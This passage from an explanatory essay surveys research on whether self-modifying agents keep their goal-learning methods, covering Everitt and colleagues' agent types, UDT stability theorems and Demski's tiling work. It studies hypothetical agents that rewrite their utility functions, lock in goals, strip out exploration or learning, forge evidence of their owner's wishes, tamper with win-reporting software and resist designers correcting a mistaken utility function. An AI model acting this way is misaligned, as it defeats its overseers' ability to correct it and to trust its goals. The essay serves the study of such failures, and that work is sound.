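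The division doesn't fit the problem of unknown goals very well. Lizard World is a hypothesis about the physical world, so the agent would keep its prior about it and go on obeying the lizards. People's values are also, at least partly, facts about their brains. A machine that treated them as physical facts would keep its prior about them too. If its value hypotheses were nosy enough, it would still fill puppy-world with rainbows, however many digits of π it learned.

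## Would the agent keep its way of learning goals if it could rewrite itself?

An agent that can edit its own program or build its own replacement might drop its method for learning goals before it has learned anything. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for research partners, Demski argues that if an agent would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are effectively fighting it. He therefore looks for designs that an agent would keep even if it could change them. Researchers say the properties of such a design *tile*, because they repeat from one moment to the next like the pattern on a tiled floor.

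### Judging the future by the present goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that picks two things at every step: an ordinary action, and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. The paper compares three agents that value these choices differently. In the table, h is the history after the next observation, γ is the discount factor, and V(h, π) is the value of everything after h if policy π chooses the actions. "Now" marks the policy or utility function the agent has, and "next" marks the one it is about to install.

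| Agent | Value of an action | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[ u_next(h) + γ × V(h, π_now) ] | Wants an easier goal |
| Ignorant | E[ u_now(h) + γ × V(h, π_now) ] | Indifferent |
| Realistic | E[ u_now(h) + γ × V(h, π_next) ] | Makes only harmless changes |

One example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that changes its utility function to "everything is worth 1", the highest possible score. The hedonistic agent sends the command because it scores each future with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as it does now even if it changes its code, so it expects no loss from damaging its own circuits. The realistic agent predicts that it would lose games if it valued every position equally. It judges that future by its current utility function, which values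 winning, so it leaves the function alone.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it rewrites itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction and show that even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every policy it installs does as well as its original policy, judged by its original utility function. The result covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess program might still tamper with the software that reports who won.

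### Which utility function is the current one?

An agent that is unsure about its goal can read "current utility function" in two ways, and only one of them protects its learning.

Suppose the garden machine averages its two value hypotheses before the nephew's letter arrives and treats the average as its goal. Vegetables are then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and flowers 0.5 × 8 = 4, whatever the owner wants. If the machine keeps learning, it will plant vegetables after one letter and flowers after the other, for an expected value of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 under the averaged goal. If it rewrites itself to ignore the letter and plant vegetables, it gets 5, so it removes its own ability to learn. Everitt and colleagues warn of this outcome for any design in which learning replaces the utility function, and credit the point to Nate Soares.

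The other reading uses the fact-checking utility function, which looks up what the owner wants and scores the crop accordingly. This function stays the same when the letter arrives, and only the machine's probabilities change. Following the letter is worth 8.1 and always planting vegetables is worth 5, so a realistic machine keeps its ability to learn. (Everitt and colleagues' utility functions score histories, not hidden facts, but Dewey's weighted average over value hypotheses is also a fixed function of the complete history.)

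This makes the learning method stable, but not necessarily good. A machine whose goal is whatever is written in the letter also has a fixed utility function. It would keep its learning method and forge the letter. The same stability makes a realistic agent resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in the utility function. Suppose they scored flowers at 96 by accident. By that score, always planting flowers is worth 48 and following the letter is worth 47.7, so the machine loses 0.3 if it lets them fix the error.

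A designer may have the agent try random actions now and then so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that such exploration rules usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove them too. Houlding's shopper doesn't need such a rule, because trying a banana already looks worthwhile to her.

### When a learner would lock in a goal

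In Everitt and colleagues' model, what the agent sees next doesn't depend on which policy it has installed, and its utility depends only on what actually happens. These conditions closely resemble the two assumptions under which choosing a policy in advance and choosing step by step lead to the same result. Without them, an updateful agent may have good reason to rewrite itself.

Counterfactual mugging is the simplest case. An updateful agent that can rewrite itself before the coin toss gains $45 on average by becoming an agent that pays, if Omega's prediction takes the change into account.

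The same reasoning applies to an updateful machine that is still learning what people value. The argument below is derived from the payoffs in Demski's puppies and rainbows example and is not a published theorem. Before the machine has observed anything, its probabilities are its prior. It foresees that if it leaves itself unchanged, it will find out what people value and produce that. If it can instead bind itself to any policy, with no utility penalty for binding and no chance of failure, it compares all the policies by their expected utility under the prior. UDT 1.1 makes the same comparison, so the machine binds itself to the policy UDT 1.1 would have chosen.

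| Situation | Expected utility if unbound | Expected utility of the best policy | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, letter right nine times in ten | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Puppies and rainbows, ordinary hypotheses | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Nosy hypotheses, other world weighted 0.95 | 95 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Nosy hypotheses, other world weighted 1 | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| Omega, before the toss | $0 | $45 | $45 |

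In the third and fourth rows, the machine locks in the goal of making rainbows, and it will make them even if it later learns that people value puppies. So a designer can't protect value learning just by building an updateful machine, because the machine has a reason to stop being updateful about its goal.

Once the machine knows it is in puppy-world, it gains nothing by binding itself to make rainbows. A machine that couldn't alter itself during its first three seconds, while it finds out which world it is in, would therefore be safe in this example. But no machine will learn everything about human values in three seconds, and the incentive to bind itself can return with every question about those values that is still open.

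A designer could also make the agent lose utility whenever it rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues would rather avoid such penalties, because some rewrites are useful. An agent might make its program faster without changing its behaviour, and it may be hard to write a penalty that spares only such changes. The right size of penalty also depends on the scales of the value hypotheses. In the fourth row, a penalty above 5 is enough. If rainbows are worth a million and rainbow-world has a prior probability of one per cent, binding gains the agent about 9,900, so the penalty must be larger than that. It would also have to cover contracts with third parties and successor machines, which can bind the agent as effectively as new code.

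### Why UDT 1.1 leaves itself alone

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a forum post, gives the usual informal argument that UDT is stable. A UDT agent already keeps every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it has no need to bind itself. Demski and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in *Understanding Trust*.

Each self-modifying action is paired with a look-alike that changes nothing inside the agent. If the action is to rewire a circuit with a soldering iron, the look-alike is to mime the rewiring so well that no outside observer could tell the difference. Any policy π that includes rewrites can then be converted into an *effective policy*, eff(π). The conversion replaces each rewrite with its look-alike and puts the responses that the rewrite would have forced directly into the policy, repeating until no rewrites are left. From the outside, eff(π) behaves exactly like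 π.

The theorem needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[ u | π₁ ] = E[ u | π₂ ]

In other words, an agent is rewarded and punished only for its outward behaviour. It may be punished for walking east, since it could have walked somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Without an assumption like this, no such theorem could hold, because agents could be punished for staying the same.

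For any policy that rewrites the agent, the effective policy does the same things without any rewriting, so by Policy Fairness it has the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 compares all policies, including the effective policy, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

This proof does not depend on what the utility function values. With ordinary value hypotheses, UDT 1.1 learns what people want and has no reason to stop. If the hypotheses are completely nosy, it makes rainbows everywhere instead of learning what people want, and it has no reason to change that either.

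The proof also extends to Geometric UDT if Policy Fairness holds under each value hypothesis separately. (This too is a derivation.) A policy with rewrites and its effective policy then have the same expected utility under every hypothesis, so they have the same gains over the fallback and the same product of gains. A machine that bargains between nosy hypotheses from the start can therefore follow the evidence about people's values and have no reason to rewrite itself, whereas the updateful machine with the same payoffs locks in rainbows. An agent that meets Eventual Learning, however, can prefer to rewrite itself, as in the repeated mugging.

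Demski and colleagues don't find their theorem very satisfying, because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation and leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed a standard for such results, the *Vingean Principle*, under which one agent should be able to trust another without predicting exactly what the other will do. For example, a chess player can trust a stronger player to find a good move without knowing which move it will be.

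### What UDT 1.0 has to assume about itself

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time and is uncertain about its other responses, so it is a better test of the principle. It is also less stable. The agent with the red and green buttons presses red if it expects its other press to be red. But pressing green both times would be worth $10, so the agent would rewrite itself to do that if it could.

Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's responses, taken singly, to be at least as good as its own. The two green presses violate this because they are best together but each looks worse than red by itself. If Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness both hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But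 Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

A further theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each rewrite changes exactly one response, which can't be the response that contains the rewrite, and it can't force another rewrite.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Forcing a later response has the same expected utility as performing the look-alike when the agent would have given that response anyway.
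- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The agent expects the later response picked by its own maximisation to be worth at least as much as the best one it could name now.
- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself is also the one that fits best with what it does now.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 formula.

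The proof compares a rewrite that forces a later response with leaving that response open. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as its look-alike together with the forced response, which is at most as good as the best available pair of a present action and a later response. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well as that best pair if it leaves the later response to its own maximisation. The last two assumptions guarantee that the agent will actually carry out this maximisation, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

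This comes closer to meeting the Vingean Principle, because the agent has to know only the rule it will follow, not what response the rule will produce. However, Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Action Coordination still excludes the two-button case. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, which are hard to define consistently.

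The Limited Self-Modification assumption is unrealistic, since a machine with access to its own code could change far more than one response. The authors expect that future theorems can relax it, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea, because it never sees all of the consequences. Locking in a goal is one such change. If the garden machine permanently stopped reading letters, no later experience could make it start again.

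### When a later decision is evidence of something else

A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay on revisable priors argued that an updateless evidential agent would probably modify itself. Its later decision may correlate with facts that are uncorrelated with its earlier decision. The earlier self can't influence those facts, even in the evidential sense, so it has no reason to let the later self act on them.

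The commenter was generalising an argument about evidential decision theory (EDT) from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each choose a machine to act for them, and each machine can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy either a machine that never pays or an updateless machine that follows EDT using her own prior and utility function. Bob has the same choice, and she thinks he is equally likely to pick either. Two updateless machines would almost certainly act alike. But Alice's choice gives her no evidence about which machine Bob picks or what it will do, and neither side can observe or predict the other.

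An updateless machine would pay. If it pays, a similar machine on Bob's side almost certainly pays too, so paying is worth about −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4, while refusing is worth about $0. Alice, however, deploys a machine that never pays. Her chance of receiving $10 is the same whichever machine she deploys, so one that pays would cost her $1 and gain her nothing. She and the updateless machine have the same prior and the same utility function, but the machine's decision is evidence about whether Bob's machine pays, and hers is not.

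Finnveden concludes that Alice would want a successor that benefits the agents whose choices correlated with hers when she chose it, and that gathers evidence about who those agents were. This successor would keep learning, but only about a question that Alice has fixed.

Demski replied that results about stability always depend on assumptions, so we should ask under what conditions an agent leaves itself alone. To rule out the objection, one would have to assume that an action has the same correlations as if the agent had earlier rewritten itself to force that action. He granted that this is a big assumption, but one of the kind he would expect to need. He cited Yudkowsky's view that the environment should respond only to the agent's policy, not to the "rituals of cognition" that produce it.

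Fine-Grained Fairness is an assumption of this kind, and Alice's situation violates it because her expected payoff depends on how her machine comes to refuse, even though its outward behaviour is the same. If she expects an updateless machine on Bob's side to pay, forcing her own machine to refuse is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5 to her. If her machine instead decides by itself to refuse, that is evidence that Bob's machine refuses as well, and the expected payoff is close to zero.

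The commenter agreed that the assumption would probably defeat the counterexample, but wouldn't rely on it in practice. A person might decide today whether to program an early AI to take some action. A thousand years later, the superintelligence it has become might face the same decision with a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's decision probably correlates mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, while the superintelligence's decision probably correlates mostly with those of other superintelligences. Demski answered that he uses such assumptions as sanity checks. He would count it as a success if UDT changed itself only when the assumptions didn't hold, and then chose a reasonable successor.

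The objection is strongest for agents that deal with others like themselves. It barely weakens the derivation about locking in rainbows, because the machine in that case decides before anything distinguishes rainbow-world from puppy-world, so a single decision determines what it does in both.

### Later work

Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. The first paper treated rewrites as a special class of actions that always work. The second gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its own computer by driving into a rock. Demski considers it an incremental improvement. Demski (2025) says in his writing notes that he took up the idea after Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems with communication between instances of UDT.

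*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the theorem about UDT 1.0, addresses the chess-move problem. It proves that if the agent misjudges the value of its own later choice by at most ε, a rewrite can look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε. If the agent faces the decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards, its average error shrinks towards zero. This is useful progress, but a small average error is weak protection against a permanent change, because an agent that misjudges itself once, early on, may lock in a goal that later accuracy won't undo. The proof also needs further assumptions about how the agent's responses fit together, unless designers require the agent to explore, and a realistic agent might want to remove that requirement.

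None of these theorems is specifically about agents that learn their goals. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski expected this line of work to apply mainly to machines whose values are already settled, and named value uncertainty as a later step. He hoped to go beyond CIRL by modelling a machine that serves people who are themselves unsure what they value. He suspected this would also explain when a machine should accept correction.

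Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling something closer to what happens at leading AI companies, as he explains in *Abram Demski*, his profile for applicants to the MATS research programme. The new model is updateful and uses *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, before anyone has worked out whether they are true. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and a second represents progress in AI. The problem is to work out when the first should trust the second.
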